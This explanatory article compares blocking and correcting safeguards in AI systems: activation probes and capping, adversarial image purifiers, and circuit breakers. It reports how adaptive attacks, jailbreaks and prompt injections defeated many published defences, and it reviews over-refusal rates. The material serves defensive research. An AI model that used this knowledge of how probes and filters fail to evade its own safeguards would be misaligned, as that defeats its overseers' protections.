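# Correcting unsafe inputs and activations versus detecting and blocking them in AI systems

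## The two strategies and how to compare them

Developers add safeguards to AI systems such as chatbots, image classifiers and software agents that carry out tasks. A safeguard acts when a user sends something dangerous or the system is about to produce something dangerous, and it can use one of two strategies. In blocking (short for detect-and-block), a classifier flags the exchange and the system stops or refuses. In correction (short for project-to-safe-region intervention), the safeguard replaces an unsafe input, internal state or action with a nearby safe one, and the system continues from there. The safe region is the set of inputs, states or actions that the safeguard treats as acceptable.

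Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to reheat soup, and the draft answer says to microwave the bowl for two minutes, which is bad advice if the bowl is metal. A blocking safeguard replaces the draft with a message that the chatbot cannot help. A correcting safeguard changes the draft to specify a microwave-safe bowl, so the person still learns how to reheat the soup. The bowl example comes from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper that applies ideas from control engineering to chatbots.

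Blocking is the more common design. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that guardrails for language models typically detect danger without specifying what the system should do next. The default is to refuse, which they argue can itself be dangerous. For example, an AI agent that declines to steer a car heading fast towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing. Refusing a chatbot request usually does less harm, and that harm falls on the person who needed the answer.

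Correction resembles an older method from control engineering called the safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as a system that monitors the controller of a vehicle or robot and overrides it only when its next action would endanger safety. Some filters then switch to a backup controller, while others compute the safe command closest to the controller's original command.

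### Activations, directions and probes

Some safeguards examine only a model's input or output text. Others examine its internal state, and explaining those requires defining a few terms.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for that token. This list is the activation, which many papers call the hidden state. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation.

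One can treat those 2,304 numbers as the coordinates of a point in 2,304-dimensional space. Some directions in that space line up with properties that people care about. A common way to find one is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as true statements and false ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The inner product, written ⟨h,v⟩, measures how far an activation h reaches along a direction v of length one. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

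A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, and the simplest probe computes only this inner product. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Their probe gives each prompt a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the system runs a countermeasure before it continues generating.

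The threshold determines when a score raises an alarm, but not what happens next. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) lists halting the answer, passing the case to a stronger checker and calling in a human as possible responses. Moving the activation is another.

### The nearest safe point

Let v be a vector of length one that points towards safe behaviour, and let τ be the threshold. The safe region is the set of activations h with ⟨h,v⟩ ≥ τ. This region is a half-space, which means it contains everything on one side of a flat boundary.

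If h already lies in the region, the nearest safe point is h itself. If it lies outside, the nearest safe point is

h + (τ − ⟨h,v⟩)v.

Every safe point has a component of at least τ along v, so any move from h into the safe region must add at least the shortfall, τ − ⟨h,v⟩, in that direction. A move can't be shorter than its component along v, so the shortest one goes straight along v and covers exactly the shortfall. This move projects h onto the half-space. Skaf (2005), in a worked example for the textbook *Convex Optimization*, compared the formula with a numerical solver on a random ten-dimensional case, and the two answers differed by less than a millionth.

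As a two-dimensional example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and τ = 2. The activation h = (1, 0.5) gives ⟨h,v⟩ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, which is 1.0 below τ. Adding 1.0 times v moves the activation to (1.6, 1.3), where the inner product is 0.96 + 1.04 = 2.0, exactly on the boundary. Its component perpendicular to v does not change. The activation (2, 2) gives 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, which is already above τ, so it is not moved.

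A blocking safeguard can use the same numbers. It computes ⟨h,v⟩ = 1.0 and, because this is less than 2, stops the answer. The two strategies can share the same detector and differ only in how they respond to its result. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calls the same learned function a classifier when it separates safe activations from unsafe ones, and a constraint when it controls what the model generates. Activation capping, the method of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), is the half-space formula above.

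Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Projection is a restrained form of it. A cruder form adds the same vector to every activation, so in the example it would also move (2, 2), which needed no correction. Tran and colleagues warn that this can make a model less useful.

### When detecting is easier than correcting

Blocking and correction both need the detector they share to be accurate. Correction also requires the model to behave differently once the activation has been changed, and a direction that detects a property well may work poorly for changing the model's behavior.

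In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous range of directions, from the plain difference between the two averages to a version adjusted for how widely the examples within each set vary. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment, and how strongly it changed the model's behaviour for a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, detection worked best with some of the adjustment, while steering worked best closer to the plain difference. The adjustment helps a detector because it gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same kind differ a lot, which would otherwise add noise to the score.

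Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe told the two apart perfectly, but pushing activations along the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Pushing along a second detecting direction, which they read off the model's output vocabulary, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in formatting marks, a single direction both detected the behaviour and switched it off every time.

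None of these experiments concerned dangerous requests. Galeone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one direction both separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and controls whether a model refuses. So the gap varies with the behaviour, and a developer has to measure it for each correction rather than rely on a good detection score.

### Errors when harm is rare

The detector's mistakes affect both strategies. A false negative is a harmful case the safeguard does not act on, and a false positive is a harmless case it does act on. When a false positive results in a refusal, researchers call it over-refusal. Two rates describe a detector: the share of harmful cases it flags and the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold to raise the first rate also raises the second, as a higher τ does in the half-space example.

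Correction can go wrong in two further ways. It can leave some of the harm in place. In its developers' tests, activation capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, leaving more than 40%. It can also degrade a good answer without anyone noticing. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that capping thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary conversations produce activations that fall below the English minimum, capping shifts them even though nothing in the conversations is unsafe.

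To see how these errors add up, suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests | Number | Under blocking | Under correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 95 | No answer | An altered answer, perhaps still harmful in part |
| Harmful, missed | 5 | The usual answer | The usual answer |
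| Harmless, flagged | about 1,000 | A refusal | An altered answer, as good as before or worse |
| Harmless, not flagged | about 998,900 | The usual answer | The usual answer |

The detector raises about 1,095 flags, and only 95 of them, about 9%, are correct. If it caught all 100 harmful requests, that share would still be about 9%, but if it flagged a tenth as many harmless requests, the share would rise to nearly half. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Laboratory tests can hide this problem. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the same detector would be correct in 99.9% of its flags. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, also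 computes the share of correct flags for assumed rates of harm of 1%, 5% and 10%.

If the system blocks the requests, each of the 1,000 people gets no answer and knows it. They can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, and the operator can count the complaints. If the system corrects the requests instead, everyone gets an answer, and many of those answers may be good, which is the main argument for correcting. But some may be too vague or subtly wrong, and the person has no reason to suspect that a safeguard is responsible. A correction that does little damage to harmless requests is therefore better for these people than blocking, but the operator has to look for the damage because few users will report it.

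But blocking is safer for the 95 flagged harmful requests. If correction left 15 of those answers harmful, the service would give 20 harmful answers, compared with 5 under blocking.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, though these are hard cases and ordinary traffic contains fewer of them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on text that AI agents receive from their tools. At its default threshold, a standard probe sent a median of 31.5% of these texts to a second check. A probe whose training included harmless texts closely matched to the attacks sent 7.4%. At these rates, stopping the agent at every flag would make it close to useless, and a mild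 correction or a second check that takes little compute becomes much more attractive.

### Three questions for each case

Safeguards as different as an image filter and a chatbot classifier can be compared on three points: how well they hold up against attackers who adapt to them; what parts of them are visible to the user, the operator and the model; and which of the errors above they make, and how often.

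The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful questions in a domain. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's interests. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output.

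That rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew about the defence. Static attacks are prepared without reference to the defence, while adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of it, often by watching which attempts fail and revising them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Across several defences on one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best static attack on each defence and 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. The attackers in that comparison could see only outcomes, whereas Nasr and colleagues also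 considered attackers with full access to a model's internals. Both results suggest that a low success rate under static attack is weak evidence for a safeguard of either type.

To get past blocking, an attacker has to evade the detector. Correction gives the attacker a second option, which is to trigger the detector and look for harm that survives the repair. However, a corrected answer is harder for the attacker to learn from than a refusal, which clearly shows that the attempt failed.

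Transparency depends on who is looking. A user can see a refusal, though perhaps not the reason for it, while a corrected answer looks like any other unless the operator labels it. An operator can log both refusals and corrections, including how far each correction moved an activation, but that distance does not indicate whether the answer got worse. A classifier that cuts off an answer from outside leaves the model's computation unchanged, whereas correcting an activation makes the later layers work from a state that the earlier layers did not produce. The text of the conversation holds no record of that change.

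## Image classifiers: purifying altered images versus rejecting them

Researchers first compared blocking and correction on a large scale in image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "truck" or "7". Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2023, but it is still useful because the attackers often knew exactly how the defence worked, and because it led to a proof about how the two strategies relate.

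An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a measure of the distance between images and a limit, ε. One common measure is the largest change to any colour value, often with a limit of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with full access to a classifier can compute its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the output, and use it to search for an adversarial image within the limit.

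Most of the experiments used two sets of small images: MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object. Some used ImageNet, a set of photographs that are harder to classify.

The safe region here is the set of natural images, those like the pictures in the classifier's training data. A detector blocks any picture that seems too far from this set. A purifier corrects a picture by replacing it with a nearby natural-looking one, which the classifier then labels.

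### MagNet: one system with both responses

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a detector with a purifier, called a reformer. Both rely on autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders only on normal images, so they expected the networks to rebuild unusual images less accurately. The distance between an image and its rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, therefore estimates how far the image lies from normal images.

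MagNet first measures the error between an image x and ae(x), an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, two more detectors compare the classifier's outputs for x and ae(x) and reject the image if they differ too much. If an image passes every detector, the reformer rebuilds it, and the classifier labels the rebuilt image instead of the original.

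MagNet uses detectors to reject images with large changes and a reformer to repair images with small ones. Meng and Chen tested this on CIFAR-10 with attacks of increasing strength. As the changes grew, the reformer repaired fewer images and the detectors caught more. MagNet's overall performance dipped at intermediate strengths, where the images were already hard to repair but not yet easy to detect, but it still rejected or correctly labelled more than 80% of the attacked images.

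On unaltered images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen set the three CIFAR-10 detectors to reject at most 0.5%, 1% and 1% of normal images, so rejections account for at most about 2.5 of the 3.8 lost points. The rest of the loss must come from images that the reformer changed enough for the classifier to mislabel them, and these errors, unlike rejections, would not be visible to a user.

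These results assume an attacker who does not know MagNet's parameters. When the attacker knew the reformer's parameters, the attack fooled it every time. Meng and Chen responded by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random. In a test of the reformer alone, this raised accuracy on attacked images from about zero to about 81%. Each attack targeted one autoencoder and mostly failed against the other seven, where accuracy was about 92%. Seven-eighths of 92% is about 81%, which accounts for the overall figure. The protection depended on the attacker preparing for only one autoencoder.

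Carlini and Wagner removed that assumption in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Their attacker knew MagNet's design but not its parameters, and altered images to fool many autoencoders at once. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, but it needed larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 0.30 without MagNet to 0.45 with it.

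The same paper tested APE-GAN, a purifier trained to turn adversarial images back into normal ones, and again the attack always succeeded. APE-GAN moved the adversarial images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 to 5.8. A detector cannot make this error because it does not alter images.

### Ten detectors against informed attackers

Detectors on their own did no better. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its parameters, and attackers who knew everything. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. All ten failed against attackers who knew everything. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple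 images.

One of these detectors gives the classifier an extra category for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detector could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of normal images. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, matching the rate of harm in the previous section's example, fewer than one in 5,000 rejected images would be adversarial.

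Another detector measured how typical an image's activations were for its category. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. This is a serious problem for detection in general, which relies on adversarial images being unusual in some way that the attacker can't remove.

The most successful detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images whose results varied. Attackers who knew about the detector still evaded it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, they needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but these were still too small for a person to see.

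### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest generated image

The purifiers that followed MagNet used better models of natural images. In *Defense-GAN* (2018), Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Training a GAN produces a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z) that resembles the training data. Defense-GAN treats everything that G can produce as the safe region. Given an image x, it looks for the z that minimises

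‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes the resulting image to the classifier.

This is the same kind of projection as in the half-space example, but there is no formula for the nearest point, so Defense-GAN has to search for it. In the main experiments, it started from ten random choices of z and improved each one over 200 steps. More steps were not always better, because a long search also reproduced some of the attacker's changes.

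Samangouei and colleagues also proposed flagging an image as an attack if the distance that remains after the search exceeds a threshold, so the same computation can be used to purify an image or reject it. They found that very small changes were hard to detect without also flagging many normal images.

In the Defense-GAN paper's MNIST tests, the strongest attack reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 14.1%, but the classifier kept 98.9% accuracy when protected by Defense-GAN. The paper attributes this to the search, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient through the whole system.

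In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued that making gradients hard to use gives little real protection. They examined nine defences from one major conference, all tested against attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial images still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a purifier, on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from a reported 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN's accuracy on attacked MNIST images fell to 55%.

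Some of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from errors in its search for the closest image its generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. Defense-GAN's search moved these images slightly, which undid the attack. A detector that rejects images far from the generator's outputs would have the same weakness, since a perfect search would find a distance of zero and accept the image. Neither purifying nor rejecting images this way can fix the classifier's errors on images the generator can produce.

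Adversarial training, which neither purifies nor rejects altered images, was the most effective defence in this evaluation. It includes adversarial images in the classifier's training so that the classifier learns to label them correctly. The classifier kept 47% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and adding PixelDefend did not improve this.

### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. Such a model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure first mixes the received image x with random noise n:

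√α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. With α = 0.9, for example, the image keeps about 95% of its strength. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that natural and adversarial images become statistically more alike as noise increases, so enough noise washes out the attacker's changes. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the original, and this limit grows with the noise. Too much noise destroys the image's content, so the developer has to choose an amount in between. DiffPure adds that amount to every image because it has no detector to pick out the harmless ones.

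DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier, and in its first results it outperformed adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked images was up to 5.44 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage reached 36 points on types of attack that were not used in the classifiers' training.

Nie and colleagues had tested DiffPure with adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) kept the same type of attack and limit on changes but estimated the gradient differently, which lowered DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 74.4% to 46.8%. Lee and Kim also tested three other purifiers, ADP, GDMP and DISCO, and compared their attack with the one most developers then considered the strongest.

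| Purifier | Accuracy under the usual adaptive attack | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

Purification remained somewhat useful. DiffPure still protected nearly half the images, and Lee and Kim improved robustness by adding noise gradually over several rounds of purification. But an earlier test had overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 27 points, even though it included an adaptive attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on such purifiers to unusable gradients, high memory use and randomness, all of which a better attack can overcome.

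Research from 2025 and 2026 has not removed these limits. *Keep It Real* (2025) lists the amount of computation diffusion purifiers need as a major drawback, and repeats the warning that a defense is not robust just because its gradient is hard to compute. *NADD* (2026) notes that many methods use little noise to preserve harmless images, which limits their protection against strong attacks. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers rarely restore the original image. They mostly smooth or redirect the attacker's changes, and diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

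How well purification works depends on what the attacker knows. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), DiffPure restored much of a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, but the attack targeted the classifier alone, without the purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simpler corrections on web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the correction and 8.3% when the attacker did. With a small amount of random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. With only 60 pages tested, the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty. Choosing how much noise to add, or where, based on each page did not improve robustness.

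### How to build a corrector from a detector

Many researchers turned to detection because they expected it to be easier than labelling adversarial images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are equivalent, ignoring computing time and a factor of two in how far an image may be altered.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust for a natural image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. A classifier that cannot reject is robust for x at distance ε/2 if it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

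Tramèr constructs a classifier robust at ε/2 from a detector robust at ε. The classifier runs the detector on an input image y. If the detector accepts y, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects y, the classifier searches within ε/2 of y for any image z that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for z. If no such image exists, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust for x at ε and the attacker has moved x to a point y at most ε/2 away.

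- If the detector accepts y, its label is correct, because y is within ε of x.
- If the detector rejects y, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image z. But the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector accepts z, and z is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

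The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image for which the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered images.

This construction is a correction method. Its safe region is the set of images that the detector accepts, and it replaces a rejected image with a nearby accepted one instead of stopping. The replacement does not have to be the original image or the nearest accepted one, as long as it has the right label.

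A toy example on the number line shows why the distance halves. Suppose the only natural images are 0, a cat, and 10, a dog. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 as a cat and everything from 9 to 11 as a dog, and it rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 8, because moving either image by up to 8 never reaches the other's label. If the attacker moves the cat to 3, a search within 4 of that point covers −1 to 7, finds only cat points and returns the right label. If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the detector still correctly rejects it, but the search now covers 1 to 9, which includes both a cat point and a dog point, so the answer could be wrong. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

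The corrector must search the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, which is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network. The theorem shows that a good detector contains enough information to correct smaller attacks, but it does not provide a practical corrector.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector produces false positives, since it also rejects natural images close to a boundary between labels.

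Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to be at least 75% accurate at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best one at the time reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Weak evaluation is a more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, and most of the developers had not tried adaptive attacks. Defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% for changes of up to 4 on the 255-point scale, and a guaranteed detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8.

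### From pixels to meaning

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One could apply it to text by counting the single-character edits that turn one prompt into another, but a limit on edits would not constrain someone attacking a language model. An attack on an image classifier has to keep the picture looking the same to people, whereas a jailbreak can replace every word of the prompt, provided the answer is still useful to the attacker. Edit distance is also a poor measure of harm, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Tramèr notes that even for images, the proof does not cover attacks that alter one patch, because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the triangle inequality.

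Images also have a correct answer to recover. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a good purifier gives the user what they needed. A request for help with a weapon usually has no harmless original to recover, and moving it to the nearest harmless request means answering a question the person did not ask. Prompt injection is closer to the image case, because the attacker adds instructions to a legitimate web page or email. But the attacker can add as much text as the page will hold, so again no small ε bounds the change.

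The weakness that Athalye and colleagues found in Defense-GAN also applies to correcting activations. A safe region learned from examples, whether of images or activations, can include points where the system still fails. Activations have an ordinary measure of distance, so a defense can compute the nearest safe point. But the attacker chooses the text, and there is no fixed limit on how far a new prompt can move the activations.

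## Circuit breakers compared with probes that stop the model

An attacker can word the same harmful request in many ways, but the answers that would satisfy it have much more in common. Circuit breakers use this similarity by retraining the model so that the activations behind harmful answers no longer produce them, whatever the prompt. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

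Both models are now old, and later research has exposed weaknesses in the method. But Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same examples and used them to stop the model, so the paper still matters as one of the few direct comparisons between changing dangerous activations and blocking the model when they are detected.

### How rerouting works

Zou and colleagues' technique, representation rerouting, needs two sets of examples. The harmful set contains short dangerous requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of the model refusing.

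Llama-3 already refused most dangerous requests, so training on those requests would have changed the activations behind its refusals instead of the ones behind harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore added training examples that kept the harmful answer but left out the request. This lowered the average attack success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the copy being retrained. For a token in a harmful example, let h be the original model's activation at some layer and h′ the retrained model's activation. The rerouting loss, which training tries to reduce, is

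ReLU(⟨h,h′⟩ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the loss is zero when h′ is at least 90 degrees away from h.

Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5. If h′ = (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so training keeps lowering it. If h′ = (4, −3), the inner product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for h′ = (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction from h.

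For examples in the retain set, training reduces the distance ‖h − h′‖ instead, which keeps the activations where they were. The total loss at step t of T is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss.

Zou and colleagues used 150 steps and set α to 10 for Llama-3, so the weight on rerouting fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rose from 0 to 5. Training first disrupts the harmful activations, then puts increasing weight on preserving other activations. For Mistral, they set α to 5.

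They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 of each model's 32 layers. To change the activations there, they trained small additions to the weights, called adapters, in layers 0 to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the trained model needs no extra computation when it runs.

### Why this is only loosely a correction

Rerouting moves activations out of a dangerous region, but not to the nearest safe point. The vectors at least 90 degrees away from h form a half-space, like the safe region in the first section. The vector in that half-space nearest to h is the zero vector, because any other vector u at right angles to h is farther away, at a distance of √(‖h‖² + ‖u‖²). Any vector in the half-space satisfies the rerouting objective equally well. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the rerouted activations often became much longer than the originals, which put them even farther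 from the zero vector.

The loss also specifies only which direction the activations should move away from, not a safe answer to aim for, so the model usually produces incoherent text. An earlier method pushed harmful activations towards a fixed random direction, but it failed to train properly on Llama-3. Zou and colleagues suggested aiming for a direction associated with refusal, or for the token that ends an answer, but left both to future work.

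A circuit breaker has no separate detector and no threshold that an operator can adjust. Retraining builds the distinction between harmful and harmless content into the model's weights, which process every request. The mechanism therefore resembles correction, but as with blocking, a user who triggers it does not get the answer they asked for.

### Results on text, images and function calls

Zou and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They averaged the success rate over ten conditions, ranging from plain requests to attacks with full access to the model's internals. Rerouting lowered the average from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3.

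Attacks on a version of Mistral with adversarial training succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, and the model scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. The attack its developers had used in training succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rerouted Mistral, but another attack succeeded 68.7% of the time. Rerouting gave more even protection across attacks, though the most successful one still worked 23.3% of the time.

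The same paper introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, and it scored slightly higher than the original model on tests of ability. Because Cygnet combines several methods, its results do not isolate the effect of rerouting.

Later evaluations with stronger or multi-turn attacks found much higher success rates. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated multi-turn attacks on the released Llama-3 circuit breaker succeeded 54.2% of the time.

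Zou and colleagues also tested a model that reads both images and text. They paired 133 harmful requests with images and altered the images to make the model comply, changing colour values by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, four times the usual limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% after rerouting. Instructing the original model to refuse unsafe requests did not help, as the attack then succeeded 96.2% of the time.

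Rerouting doesn't solve the problem that the purifiers in the previous section failed to solve. An attacker can still make a model mistake a cat for a dog, because neither label is harmful and so nothing triggers the circuit breaker. Rerouting protects against altered images only when they lead to harmful answers.

The test for AI agents used 100 requests for harmful actions through function calls, the structured commands that let a model send an email or open a web page. Llama-3-8B complied with 58% of them before rerouting and 8% after. Some providers let a developer force the model to make a call, which removes its chance to refuse. With this setting, rerouting lowered compliance from 82% to 14%, while a safety instruction lowered it only to 78%. After rerouting, the model's score on harmless function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

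### The comparison with blocking

To test blocking, Zou and colleagues left the original models unchanged and trained probes to tell activations on the harmful set from activations on the retain set. One was a linear probe, like the inner-product probe in the first section, and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). The probes read one layer at every token of the answer. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a refusal.

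Either method could stop more attacks by spoiling more answers to harmless requests, so a fair comparison requires similar false positive rates. Zou and colleagues set the probes' thresholds to match the circuit breakers' false positive rate on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They counted both refusals and incoherent text as false positives. All figures in the table are percentages, and all but the last row are attack success rates.

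| Condition | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, MLP probe | Mistral, rerouting | Llama-3, linear probe | Llama-3, MLP probe | Llama-3, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Automated attack without internal access | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Automated attack with internal access | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
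| Attack on the model's numerical inputs | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Over-refusal on WildChat | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Without either defence, the averages were 80.6% for Mistral and 32.6% for Llama-3, so blocking achieved most of the improvement. Rerouting did better on average for both models, but on Mistral the MLP probe did better against hand-written jailbreaks and the attack on numerical inputs. About half of rerouting's average lead on Mistral comes from plain requests, which involve no attempt at evasion.

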